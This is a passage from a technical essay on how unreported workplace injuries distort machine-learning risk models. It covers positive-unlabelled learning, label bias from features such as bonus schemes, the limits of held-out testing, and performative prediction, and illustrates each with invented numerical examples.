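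If deaths are a fair guide to hazards, the nonfatal records rank these states in roughly the wrong order. But a state with a lot of roofing work could have more deaths and fewer sprains even if everyone reported honestly. Generous benefits also make it easier for an injured worker to take time off, which makes the injury recordable. The pattern is consistent with underreporting but doesn't prove it.

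In the third example, s rises with severity. Suppose 80 workers have minor injuries with s = 0.25 and 20 have severe ones with s = 0.75. Rosenman's Michigan study implied similar probabilities for all diagnosed disorders and for long absences, respectively. The dataset contains 20 minor injuries and 15 severe ones. Severe injuries make up 20% of the true injuries but 43% of the recorded ones, so a model trained to predict severity would estimate more than twice the true chance that an injury is severe. If workers started to report minor injuries as fully as severe ones, the number of records would rise from 35 to 75 and the severe share would fall to 20%, even though safety had not changed.

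The same distortion may appear in international statistics. *The Relationship between Free Press and Under-Reporting of Non-Fatal Occupational Injuries* compares countries by the number of deaths per recorded injury in 2015. It concludes that a high ratio reflects missing nonfatal injuries rather than deadlier accidents, and that the ratio is related to press freedom. The link to press freedom is weaker evidence than the fact that leaving out minor injuries makes the average recorded injury look more lethal, because countries with a free press differ from others in many ways.

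Severity can also change how a model ranks jobs. Suppose roofers and packers both have 10 true injuries per 100 workers, but half of the roofers' injuries are severe and only a tenth of the packers' are. With the same reporting probabilities as before, the roofers have 5 records and the packers 3, so a model trained on those records would rank roofing as more dangerous. That ranking might suit an employer who cares mainly about severe injuries, but the weight it gives to minor injuries would depend on reporting habits rather than on anyone's judgement of how much those injuries matter.

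### Why more records do not help

Missing injuries cause a systematic error, and collecting more years of data reduces only random error. More data can even make a model's ranking less likely to be right. Suppose sites A and B have 100 workers each, and A is more dangerous but underreports so much that its recorded injuries vary by chance around 3 a year, compared with 4 at B. In about 28% of years, A would still record more injuries than B, and a model trained on one of those years would rank the sites correctly. With 100 times as much data, the expected totals are 300 and 400, and the chance of a correct ranking is below one in 10,000.

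Theoretical work on label noise also finds errors that no amount of data can remove. *Label Noise* (2024) proves a limit on the accuracy of any classifier that learns only from noisy labels. In some regions of the feature space, those labels may contain too little information about the true ones for a two-class classifier to guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) finds a minimum error proportional to the amount of noise, which it gives as a reason to obtain some clean labels.

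These theorems apply only loosely to injuries. They concern worst cases, and their measure of error is the number of wrong yes-or-no answers. Injuries are so rare that a model could answer "no" for every worker in every month and seldom be wrong, whether or not workers report. Employers usually want a ranking or a probability, and for those the multiplication by s(x) is a more direct concern.

A better algorithm can't separate r from s using the same records. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, explain why, using patients whose illness may appear only after a study ends. A patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or may be a case that doctors haven't yet found. The likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the data, depends only on the product of the probability of being ill and the probability of being diagnosed if ill. Doubling one and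 halving the other therefore leaves the fit unchanged. Similarly, Site A's 3 records per 100 workers fit r = 0.10 and s = 0.3, r = 0.06 and s = 0.5, and r = 0.03 and s = 1 equally well. Statisticians call r and s *non-identifiable* because different values predict exactly the same data.

Counts of other events pose the same difficulty. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (Wu, Jiang and Xie, 2025), whose data include emergency calls in Atlanta, notes that infinitely many combinations of true count and reporting bias fit a single reported count. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) similarly notes that records alone can't show whether a neighbourhood's unusual crime figures reflect residents reporting less, police recording differently, or less crime.

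Since s cannot exceed 1, the records imply that site A must have at least 3 true injuries per 100 workers. A useful upper limit requires other information or an assumption.

One possible assumption is that the data contain an *anchor*, a group whose members are almost certain to be positive. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) works out how much an anchor helps if every fraud has the same chance of detection. If some type of case is always fraudulent, the share of those cases with a fraud label equals the detection rate. If the analyst knows only a minimum probability of fraud for the riskiest type, the detection rate can only be narrowed to a range. Workplaces rarely offer a good anchor because few jobs injure nearly everyone. Suppose the most dangerous job injures at least 20% of its workers a year, and 8% of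 its workers have a recorded injury. Then s, the share of injuries that are recorded, is between 0.08 and 0.4, and this range is valid only if s is the same in every job.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

Machine learning researchers have studied this kind of data since the early 2000s under the name *positive-unlabelled learning*. The recorded positives are real, but the remaining cases mix negatives with missed positives. Bekker and Davis give the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. If a patient's record doesn't list diabetes, the patient may not have the disease or may never have been tested for it. Injury data have the same structure, so a modeller should treat cases with no recorded injury as unlabelled rather than negative.

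Cybersecurity has a close parallel. *STRisk* (Hammouchi, Nejjari and colleagues, 2024) builds a model of which US organisations hackers are likely to breach. The researchers had 795 publicly reported incidents and drew their negative cases from organisations that had reported none. Some of those organisations had probably suffered a breach without disclosing it, so the researchers tried to find and relabel them before training. Companies may keep quiet about breaches for much the same reason that site managers don't report injuries.

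Methods for positive-unlabelled data need an assumption about which positives receive labels. The simplest, *selected completely at random*, is that every positive has the same chance of being labelled. Then s is constant, and one number is enough to correct every prediction. The Michigan figures contradict this assumption for injury claims, because workers with long absences filed far more often than others.

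Under the more general assumption, *selected at random*, the chance that a true injury is recorded, s(x), can depend on the features x but on nothing else. The name is confusing, because the labels can be heavily biased. A modeller who knew s(x) could correct for the bias. If s(x) = 0.25 for night-shift cleaners, each recorded injury among them stands for about four true ones.

Employers don't normally know s(x). *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) explains that learning it from the data requires the reporting probability to depend on fewer features than the injury probability does. If reporting depends only on the shift, while injuries depend on shift, job and age, then s(x) is constant within the night shift, and differences in reported injury rates between jobs on that shift reflect differences in risk. Finding the value of s(x) for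 each shift requires a further assumption, such as an anchor.

Weng and Engelhard's simulations show that the accuracy of a positive-unlabelled method can depend heavily on choosing the right features. They created 4,000 artificial patients whose illness depended on two features and whose time of diagnosis depended on two others. When they specified which two features affected diagnosis, the method performed almost as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. When they included all four features in both parts of the model, it failed completely. Most methods also did worse when the patients at highest risk tended to be diagnosed late. The equivalent in workplace safety is a dangerous site that reports few of its injuries.

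Such a clean division of features is hard to justify in a workplace. Job insecurity, for example, may both stop workers from reporting injuries and make them accept dangerous tasks. Some causes of silence, such as a supervisor's temper, don't appear in the data. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) notes that neither assumption holds if labelling depends on unobserved variables, and says modelling is impossible until those variables become available. The product r(x)s(x) would still be correct on average across supervisors, but a correction based on that average could be badly wrong for a particular crew.

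### Errors that resemble underreporting

Underreporting is easy to confuse with four other problems that have different remedies.

| Problem | How it differs from underreporting | Workplace example |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Errors are unrelated to the features and can go in either direction | A clerk enters some injuries on the wrong worker's row |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after certain decisions | Only workers in noisy areas have hearing tests |
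| Poorly chosen proxy | The label may be accurate but measures the wrong thing | Sprains serve as a measure of explosion risk |
| Missing data | The gap is visible | A site never files its annual summary |

Label noise is symmetric when positives and negatives flip at the same rate, and class-conditional when each class has its own rate. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) notes that much of the earlier work covered only these two types, and examines noise that also depends on the features. Underreporting with a constant s is an extreme case of class-conditional noise, because injuries turn into "no injury recorded" but the reverse never happens. When s varies, the noise depends on the features, and methods designed for the simpler types are not enough.

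Labels are selective when a decision determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay loans only if it lends to them. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examines the recovery of comatose patients after cardiac arrest. Of 2,676 patients, 1,650 had died after doctors withdrew life support, so nobody could know whether they would have recovered. The paper compares ten ways of handling these unknown outcomes. The resulting models performed similarly on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another put the chance above 10%.

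Injury data are worse than the patient data Schoeffer and colleagues used because a missed injury looks exactly like a safe month, whereas they knew which patients had unknown outcomes. One advantage of injury data is that researchers can ask workers, who know about their injuries even if their employers don't.

Underreporting is a separate problem from choosing a poor proxy. The injury rate at Texas City would have been a poor guide to explosion risk even if every worker had reported every injury. A model of explosion risk trained on an incomplete log of sprains would have both problems.

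Standard methods for missing data start from a visible gap, such as a summary that a site never filed, but a filed summary that omits injuries shows no gap. An analyst could treat every "no injury recorded" as a missing value, but those values would not be missing at random. Bekker and colleagues point out that only positive cases can receive a label, so whether a label is missing always depends on the outcome the analyst wants to know.

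### When an extra feature makes a model worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when labels contain systematic errors, it can be wrong to assume that a useful feature will improve the predictions and that training will ignore a useless one. Model builders often include every available column on that assumption.

Their main example is a model that predicts future arrests as a substitute for future crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. But the same policing makes that person more likely to be arrested again. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, adding it to the model will improve predictions of arrests but worsen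 predictions of crimes.

The general result is that leaving out a feature reduces the average squared error in predicting the true outcome if, among cases alike on the model's other features, that feature rises with the label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. The published version of this rule assumes that the prediction changes by a fixed amount as the feature changes. The preprint (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) lets that amount depend on the other features, so its version covers any yes-or-no feature. The preprint also proves that extra features help when the label differs from the truth only by independent, additive noise. They help when s is constant too, because no feature can then predict which injuries go unrecorded.

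A column showing whether a site has a bonus scheme could cause the same problem as the neighbourhood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all sites pay a bonus for low injury counts, and that the bonus doesn't affect hazards but cuts s from 0.8 to 0.4. Sites average five true injuries a year, though some are more dangerous than others. If two sites each recorded four injuries last year, the one with the bonus probably had more true injuries, since a larger share went unrecorded. But the model predicts fewer recorded injuries there next year, because bonus sites record fewer on average.

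| Site with four recorded injuries last year | True injuries expected next year | Prediction with the bonus column | Prediction without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has a bonus | 6.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| No bonus | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

These figures assume that the sites' underlying injury rates follow a gamma distribution with a mean and variance of 5, and that yearly injuries vary randomly around those rates. With the bonus column, the model ranks the more dangerous site as the safer one. Without it, the model predicts the same number of injuries for both sites, which is too low for each, but its average squared error is smaller. But a developer who checked the predictions against next year's log would conclude that the bonus column had improved the model.

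The example assumes that bonuses suppress reporting, which the evidence hasn't established. If they don't, the column does no harm. If bonuses prevent enough injuries, bonus sites have fewer true injuries as well as fewer records, and the column could help. Whether to use the column depends on how it relates to true injuries, which can't be determined from the log.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced the same obstacle with 25,918 real felony arrests. They had no data on the crimes people later committed, so they simulated them under various assumptions about neighbourhood and crime. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved the predictions under some assumptions and worsened them under others. They had firmer evidence from health care, where the data included a measure of actual need as well as the label, which was medical spending. A model with 128 health variables found more high-need patients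 than a 150-variable model that also included past spending and demographics. This held for every size of care programme they considered, although the data were a synthetic copy of the original, made to protect patients' privacy.

Even with the bonus column removed, a risk model that includes site size would still pick up part of any effect of bonuses on reporting, because rate-based incentives are more common at large sites. The bonus column may also be more useful outside the risk model, for estimating s.

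### When safety measures affect both injuries and records

Past safety decisions complicate the labels further. If a company sends an adviser to some of its sites, injuries there may fall, and workers may also become more willing to report them. The sites in the historical data then differ both in their hazards and in the probability that an injury is reported, partly because of the adviser.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, examined this combination in data from a medical care programme for high-risk patients. The programme's algorithm used the cost of care as a label for medical need. Among patients outside the programme, the label missed 39% of those with high need and wrongly marked 37% of those without it. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 13% and 64%, so a single error rate would describe neither group well.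 The researchers suggest that enrolled patients cost more because they were supervised more closely, even when they were no sicker.

The same could happen with the safety adviser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser would reduce a site's true injuries from 10 to 6 and raise s from 0.3 to 0.7.

| | Without adviser | With adviser |
|---|---:|---:|
| True injuries | 10 | 6 |
| Recorded injuries | 3 | 4.2 |
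| Recorded injuries ÷ an average s of 0.5 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Recorded injuries ÷ the correct s for each case | 10 | 6 |

The adviser prevents four injuries but appears to cause more than one. Comparing otherwise identical sites wouldn't remove the error, because the adviser changes reporting at those sites too. Correcting for underreporting with one average value of s makes the apparent harm twice as large. A modeller needs one value of s for sites with the adviser and another for sites without.

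Guerdan and colleagues' method uses separate error rates for cases with and without an intervention. It also reweights the cases so that those with the intervention resemble the whole population. In tests based on randomised trials in health care and employment, models that corrected for only one of the two problems were considerably less reliable.

The method makes demanding assumptions. Its basic form allows error rates to differ between sites with and without the adviser, but not between, say, night and day shifts, although the researchers suggest ways to relax this. Every type of site must have had some chance of getting the adviser and some chance of not getting one. The data must also include everything that influenced both the decision to send the adviser and the later injuries, which is a lot to expect of a company's records. If a manager sent the adviser to a site because of a worrying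 conversation in the canteen, the dataset probably doesn't include that reason.

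## What workplace risk models predict and what their accuracy scores measure

The harm from unreported injuries depends on what a model predicts. Some models rank workplaces by expected number of injuries, and others estimate which workers will get hurt. A third group uses accident reports to predict what kind of injury a task is likely to cause, or how serious it will be. Researchers usually train and test all of these models on reported injuries, so a high accuracy score is weaker evidence than it looks.

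Safety departments report that they already use AI widely. *AI in Workplace Safety Moves Beyond Experimentation* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) describes a survey of 1,053 US safety leaders and professionals, in which 20% reported extensive AI integration across their safety programmes, 62% reported moderate or limited use, 16% were exploring or piloting it, and 2% had no current use or plans. The National Safety Council produced the survey with Wolters Kluwer Enablon, which sells safety software and benefits if adoption looks normal. "AI" could also mean a tool that drafts inspection notes, so the figures don't show how many employers use models trained on injury records.

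### Ranking sites for inspection

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, so it matters which ones they choose. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA chose some inspection sites using a survey in which employers reported totals from their injury logs. Each year, OSHA put about 3,500 sites with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next-highest rates on a secondary one. If a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, software picked sites at random.

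*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery to measure how inspections affect serious injuries, meaning those that cause days away from work. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

They then examined whether OSHA could have chosen better sites. Their main dataset has 16,141 entries from the lists for 2001 to 2010, each describing one site in one year. The label is the average yearly number of serious injuries that the employer reported for that year and the next four. The features include the site's industry, region, working hours, inspection history, record of paying bills and, above all, its earlier reported injuries. One model, a Super Learner, combines several algorithms to predict how many serious injuries a site would report without an inspection. Another, a causal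 forest, compares similar sites that were and weren't selected in the lottery to estimate how many injuries an inspection would prevent at each.

According to Johnson and colleagues, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the sites where the causal forest predicted that inspections would reduce injuries most. Inspecting the sites predicted to have the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. Their Regulatory Review article, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, estimates the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade, with no increase in the inspection budget.

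The Super Learner was accurate by the usual standard. The researchers trained it on a random half of the sites and tested it on the other half, repeating this 250 times. In the typical test, its predictions accounted for 68% of the variation in serious injuries among uninspected sites. Some of that accuracy comes easily because a site with 2,000 workers will nearly always report more injuries than one with 50. The rest shows that the model can predict how many injuries employers will report, which isn't quite the same as how many their workers will have.

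Johnson and colleagues discuss this difficulty in an online appendix. They cite a comparison of employers' OSHA survey answers with compensation claims, published by Minnesota's labour department, which found no systematic underreporting. OSHA also audited a random sample of employers and found low rates of misreporting. But the audits compared the survey answers with the employers' own logs, so they could detect copying errors but not injuries that workers never reported. Compensation claims also miss many of these injuries. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that younger workers, people with less serious injuries and workers in states with less generous compensation are less likely to report.

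The researchers reduced the problem by counting only injuries with days away from work, which employers record more reliably than minor ones. They also checked their result by dropping every site that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping. The estimated effect of being on the inspection schedule rose from about 3.5% to about 4%, a change too small to mean much given the statistical uncertainty.

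According to the appendix, underreporting makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, provided that inspections don't affect reporting. That is right for the 9% reduction but not for the estimate of 2.4 injuries prevented. If employers recorded three-quarters of serious injuries whether or not an inspector came, the percentage would be correct but the true number prevented would be 3.2.

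Choosing which sites to inspect also requires the reporting probability s to be similar across sites. In an invented example, an inspection would prevent four injuries at a site that records 25% of its injuries, and two at a site that records 90%. Recorded injuries would fall by 1 at the first site and 1.8 at the second, so a model trained on the records would rank the second site higher, even though inspecting the first would prevent more injuries. One of the model's features is the number of days an injured worker must wait for compensation under state law. This waiting period could easily have more effect on whether workers take time off and report an injury than on whether they get hurt.

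The claim that OSHA could have doubled the benefit is fairly credible for the sites in the study. These sites got onto OSHA's lists only by reporting a lot of injuries. Those on the primary list averaged 12.8 per 100 full-time workers and those on the secondary list 7.0, against 2.3 across private workplaces, so few of these employers can have been hiding nearly all their injuries. The claim is much less informative about dangerous sites that report almost nothing. OSHA added some sites to its lists because they had ignored the survey or reported suspiciously low rates, but Johnson and colleagues left these out because they doubted the data. That was sensible for measuring the effect of inspections, but the model was therefore never tested on the sites where underreporting is most likely.

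OSHA's older method had the same weakness. A University of Pennsylvania researcher, writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, complained that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many fully compliant firms and misses firms whose rates are low only because their reporting is inaccurate. A better forecast of reported injuries would help OSHA avoid inspecting compliant firms, but it would still miss the firms that underreport.

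### Scoring individual workers

Predicting which worker will get hurt is much harder. Sadeqi, Asgarian and Sibilia (2019), in *Prediction of Workplace Injuries*, tried to do it with records from several organisations. Two of the three worked for Cority, a safety software company. They described each employee in 2016 with 38 features, such as age, number of absences and their site's risk assessment scores. The label was whether the employee was injured in 2017, which happened to between 1% and 7% of employees, depending on the dataset.

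Because one organisation has few injuries to learn from, the researchers added data from another. They trained XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, on 12,225 employees of the first organisation and 46,046 of the second, then tested it on 3,057 other employees of the first. The best version had a precision of 0.11, so 11 of every 100 workers it flagged had an injury on record. Its recall was 0.12, so it flagged 12% of the workers with a recorded injury. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.12, twice that of a model trained on the first organisation alone.

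These scores are low and based on few cases. If between 1% and 7% of the test group were injured, the model correctly flagged between 4 and 26 people. It still did better than chance, since a randomly chosen worker would have had at most a 7% chance of injury.

Missing reports make the precision hard to interpret, because some of the 89 "false alarms" in every 100 may be workers who got hurt and didn't report it. If half of all injuries went unrecorded, regardless of who had them, the true precision would be 0.22 and the recall would still be 0.12. But if the model mainly picks out people who tend to report, its recall for true injuries would be lower than 0.12. Using the number of absences as a feature may have this effect, because someone who stays home when unwell may also be more likely to take time off for a strained back, which makes the injury recordable.

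When an organisation borrows data from another, the method gives more weight to outside workers who resemble the organisation's own staff. This corrects for a different mix of ages or jobs, but not for different reporting habits. If the outside organisation records 80% of its injuries and the borrowing organisation records 40%, two workers with identical features and risks, one at each organisation, have different chances of a positive label.

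Sadeqi and colleagues also tried to compensate for the rarity of injuries, either by removing some uninjured workers' records or by adding copies and blends of injured workers' records. Removing records worked better. Neither approach helps with underreporting, because neither adds information about injuries that nobody recorded.

In its most ambitious part, the paper plots the probability of injury against age, adjusting for job tenure, and suggests that such a curve may have a causal interpretation. With these labels, the curve could equally show how age affects reporting. The evidence on whether younger workers report less is conflicting, so it is hard to say in which direction underreporting would distort the curve. *A comprehensive survey on machine learning for workplace injury analysis* (Vivian, Bauder and Khoshgoftaar, 2025) treats demographic analysis as one of the field's three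 main areas, alongside risk prediction and return to work. A group that reports fewer of its injuries will look safer in any such analysis.

Some worker-level models don't use the employer's log. *Prevalence of and factors associated with work-related musculoskeletal disorders among orthopedic nurses* takes its labels from a cross-sectional study of 904 nurses, so a nurse with a bad back can count as a case without an entry in the log. A cross-sectional study looks at people at one point in time, so it can identify nurses who already have a disorder, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on it can predict who will develop one.

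### Predicting the injury from the report

In 2016, Tixier, Hallowell and colleagues took a different approach in *Application of Machine Learning to Construction Injury Prediction*, starting with the text of 5,298 accident reports from more than 470 contractors. A program searched each report for 80 features of the work that someone could have seen before the accident. For example, it would extract welding, grinding, tank and confined workspace from a report about a worker who hurt an eye while welding and grinding inside a tank.

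Tixier and colleagues then trained two kinds of decision-tree model to predict the type of injury, the body part, the source of energy (such as gravity or motion) and the severity. For the first three, the models scored between 0.24 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is no better than a baseline forecast and 1 is perfect. The models could not predict severity, which the researchers thought might be mostly random or might depend on information missing from the features.

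In earlier work, the same program had extracted both the features and most of the outcomes, so the models might have been learning patterns that the program introduced. Baker, Hallowell and Tixier (2019), in *AI-based Prediction of Independent Construction Safety Outcomes from Universal Attributes*, avoided this problem by using outcomes that safety staff had entered separately. Using a set of more than 90,000 reports from one oil and gas company, they trained three types of model on 90% of the reports available for each outcome and tested them on the rest.

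| Outcome | Number of categories | Best average F1 score | Random guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Type of incident | 6 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Body part | 6 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Type of injury | 4 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Severity | 2 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Baker and colleagues say that severity "can be predicted with high skill", which is a generous description of 0.59 against 0.44. The severity label is also less reliable than it sounds, because it depends on how the injury is treated. It separates first aid from medical treatment or restricted duties, which is close to the line that decides whether a US employer must log an injury. The same injury can therefore get a different label if the employer has a reason to prefer ice to a prescription.

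As Baker and colleagues explain, these models predict the outcome of an incident given that it has occurred. They don't estimate how likely an accident is. Strictly, they predict the outcome given that someone has reported the incident. When minor injuries go unreported, a model will overestimate severity. Similarly, if scaffolders report most of their cuts but few of their strains, it will overestimate the chance that an injury is a cut, and the company might buy better gloves when it needs a hoist to prevent strains.

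Tixier and colleagues describe their reports as representative of the true distribution of injury severity. The reports are more representative than those in earlier studies, which used only severe accidents. Of the 1,828 reports they used for severity, 83% concerned pain or first aid, so the contractors were recording many injuries that would never reach an OSHA log. But the reports can't show how many other minor injuries went unrecorded.

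Pooling data from several companies makes such differences harder to interpret. *Safer Together* (2023) found that models trained on shared accident data predicted injuries better than models trained on one company's data. Strains make up 34% of its training cases in construction and 33% in electricity transmission and distribution, but only 15% in oil and gas. Oil and gas workers may strain themselves less often, or report it less. Part of the gap probably comes from classification, because only the oil and gas data have a separate category for pain.

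Newer studies use language models, which can read a report without a hand-built list of features. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Early Detection of Anomaly Work Injury Cases* looks for unusual cases among 110,346 work injuries, not limited to construction, that one rehabilitation company in Hong Kong handled from 2001 to 2024. This approach may extract more information from each report, but it can't recover unreported injuries, because every injury in the data had already been reported and passed on to the company.

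### Cameras and wearable sensors

Safety systems that use cameras and wearable sensors can avoid injury records, so their data doesn't have to depend on what workers report. *An Industrial Workplace Alerting and Monitoring Platform to Prevent Workplace Injury* (2022) proposes detecting unsafe activity with pose estimation, which works out the position of a person's body from images. The label in such a system is a posture, such as lifting with a bent back, or a near miss, such as a forklift passing too close to someone.

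However, these labels don't record injuries. A system could detect every bent back correctly and still predict injuries poorly if they mainly come from the weight of the boxes or the length of the shift. If a developer uses the injury log to decide which postures are dangerous, underreporting affects the labels again. Near misses avoid this problem only if a machine detects them, because workers can leave a near miss unreported even more easily than an injury.

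### Why a held-out test cannot reveal the problem

Developers usually test a model on *held-out* data, cases they kept out of training. This is a good way to catch a model that fits the quirks of its training cases and fails on new ones, but it can't reveal underreporting, because injuries are missing from the test data for the same reasons they are missing from the training data.

Reporting habits alone can produce a high accuracy score. Two factories of the same size might each have 20 injuries every year, with one recording about 16 of them and the other about 4. A model given last year's records would predict next year's very well, but the difference it predicts between the factories would come entirely from reporting, since they are equally dangerous.

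A model that ranks workers correctly by true risk can also score lower than one that ranks them incorrectly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has four crews of 1,000 workers each.

| Crew | True injuries | Reporting probability s | Recorded injuries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cleaners | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Loaders | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Fitters | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| Drivers | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |

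One model ranks the crews by true risk, with cleaners first and drivers last, and another ranks them by recorded risk, with fitters first and cleaners last. A common score for a ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen injured worker ranks above a randomly chosen uninjured one, with ties counting as half. Ranking at random scores 0.5.

| Model | AUC on recorded injuries | AUC on true injuries |
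|---|---:|---:|
| Ranks by true risk | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Ranks by recorded risk | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The developer sees only the middle column, where the model that ranks crews by true risk appears worse than guessing. Any sensible developer would discard it and keep the model that ranks the most dangerous crew last. Neither more test data nor more training data would help.

The example is extreme, and real reporting rates may not vary this much between crews in one company. If s were the same for everyone, the model that ranks by true risk would perform best on both measures. But the developer cannot tell from the test which case applies.

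Testing a model at new sites is a stricter check, but it has the same weakness if those sites report injuries in a similar way. When Johnson and colleagues applied their model to sites outside the randomised sample, its predictions accounted for 70% of the variation in serious injuries, slightly more than before. This is good evidence that the model works for other employers on the same lists, but it doesn't show whether the model predicts injuries those employers didn't report. A fall in accuracy at a new company would also be hard to interpret, since the company might have different hazards or reporting habits.

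Model builders vary a good deal in how much attention they give to underreporting. Johnson and colleagues discuss it at length and choose their label partly to limit it. Sadeqi and colleagues name scarce labels and the rarity of injuries as the main challenges, but don't discuss unreported injuries. Baker and colleagues say their method is limited by working conditions that their features can't capture and by the lack of data on days when nothing went wrong. They don't mention missing reports, although a day with an unreported injury would look just like one of those uneventful days.

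Recent reviews of report-based models include *A Review of Machine Learning for Analysing Accident Reports* (Shayboun, Kifokeris and Koch, 2025) and *Predicting Occupational Accident Risk from Textual Data* (Rosyidiin, Singgih and Sudiarno, 2026). Baker and colleagues recommend that researchers test how much their method improves people's decisions, which a held-out test can't show. But in a trial that counted only recorded injuries, a model would still look successful if it led people to report fewer injuries.

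## When the prediction changes what is reported

A risk model can also change the records that its developers will use to train the next version. Suppose a company sends each site manager a forecast of next year's injuries, and managers with high forecasts come under pressure to bring the number down. Some will fix hazards. Others will make it clear to workers that they don't want injuries such as back strains reported. Both responses reduce the number of injuries in the log, which the company then uses to train its next model.

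A deployed model has an *effect on hazards* if it changes how many people get hurt, and an *effect on reporting* if it changes how many of their injuries get recorded. Machine learning researchers would call both *performative prediction*, meaning that deploying the model changes the data developers later use to train and judge it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was futile because people would react to the forecasts. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will still come true after people react to it, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. In a workplace, a forecast can come true this way because people stop reporting injuries.

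### A model and the data it produces

Standard machine learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source that the model cannot affect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped this assumption. They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears once a model with those parameters is in use. Each case z consists of features and a label, and a loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on it. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model's own deployment produces:

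PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Changing a model's parameters changes both its predictions and the cases used to test them, so a model can be the best in two senses.

- A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. If its developers retrain it on those data, they get the same model back.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all, when each model is tested on the data that it would produce itself.

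Developers can check stability with the data they have. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimality is much harder to check because it depends on what would have happened under every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data collected after deploying one never give its developers a reason to change it.

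Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity γ sets a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards, and the smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value.

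If a model predicts a single injury rate and uses squared error as its loss, γ and β are both 2, so their ratio is 1. Retraining therefore converges if raising the forecast by one injury changes the recorded number by less than one.

Without such a limit, there may be no stable model for retraining to converge to. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is always 1 if the prediction is below one half and always 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

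### Settling on the wrong number

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has 10 true injuries per 100 workers every year, whatever the model predicts. The forecast affects only reporting. If the model predicts p recorded injuries per 100 workers, the reporting probability is

s = 0.9 − 0.05p

The number of recorded injuries is therefore 10 × (0.9 − 0.05p), or 9 − 0.5p. Each year the company retrains the model on the latest log, so the new prediction equals the number recorded under the old one:

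new p = 9 − 0.5 × old p

| Year | Prediction | Reporting probability s | Recorded injuries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the model | None | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.68 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 0.62 | 6.2 |
| Eventually | 6.0 | 0.60 | 6.0 |

The first forecast is twice the number of injuries that the site goes on to record. The error then halves every year, and the prediction settles at 6, where it matches the records exactly. By then, 40% of injuries go unrecorded, compared with 10% before the company had a model. Someone who looked only at the forecasts and the log would think the model did poorly in its first year and then learned.

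The harm depends on how strongly people respond. If s were 0.9 − 0.005p, the prediction would settle at about 8.6 and the site would still record 86% of its injuries. The example also assumes that people respond only to the latest forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in the basic framework, a model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. But if workers saw a colleague lose a job after reporting an injury in year 1, a lower forecast in year 2 may not persuade them to report their own injuries.

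### Success and silence look the same

Recorded injuries fell from 9 to 6 at this site because people stopped reporting. A site where the model prevented injuries could produce exactly the same records. Suppose that s stays at 0.9 and that managers respond to a high forecast by fixing hazards, so that the number of true injuries is 10 − 5p/9. The site then records 9 − 0.5p injuries, as before, so the predictions follow the same path and settle at 6.

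| | Effect on reporting only | Effect on hazards only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction | 6 | 6 |
| Recorded injuries | 6 | 6 |
| True injuries | 10 | 6.7 |
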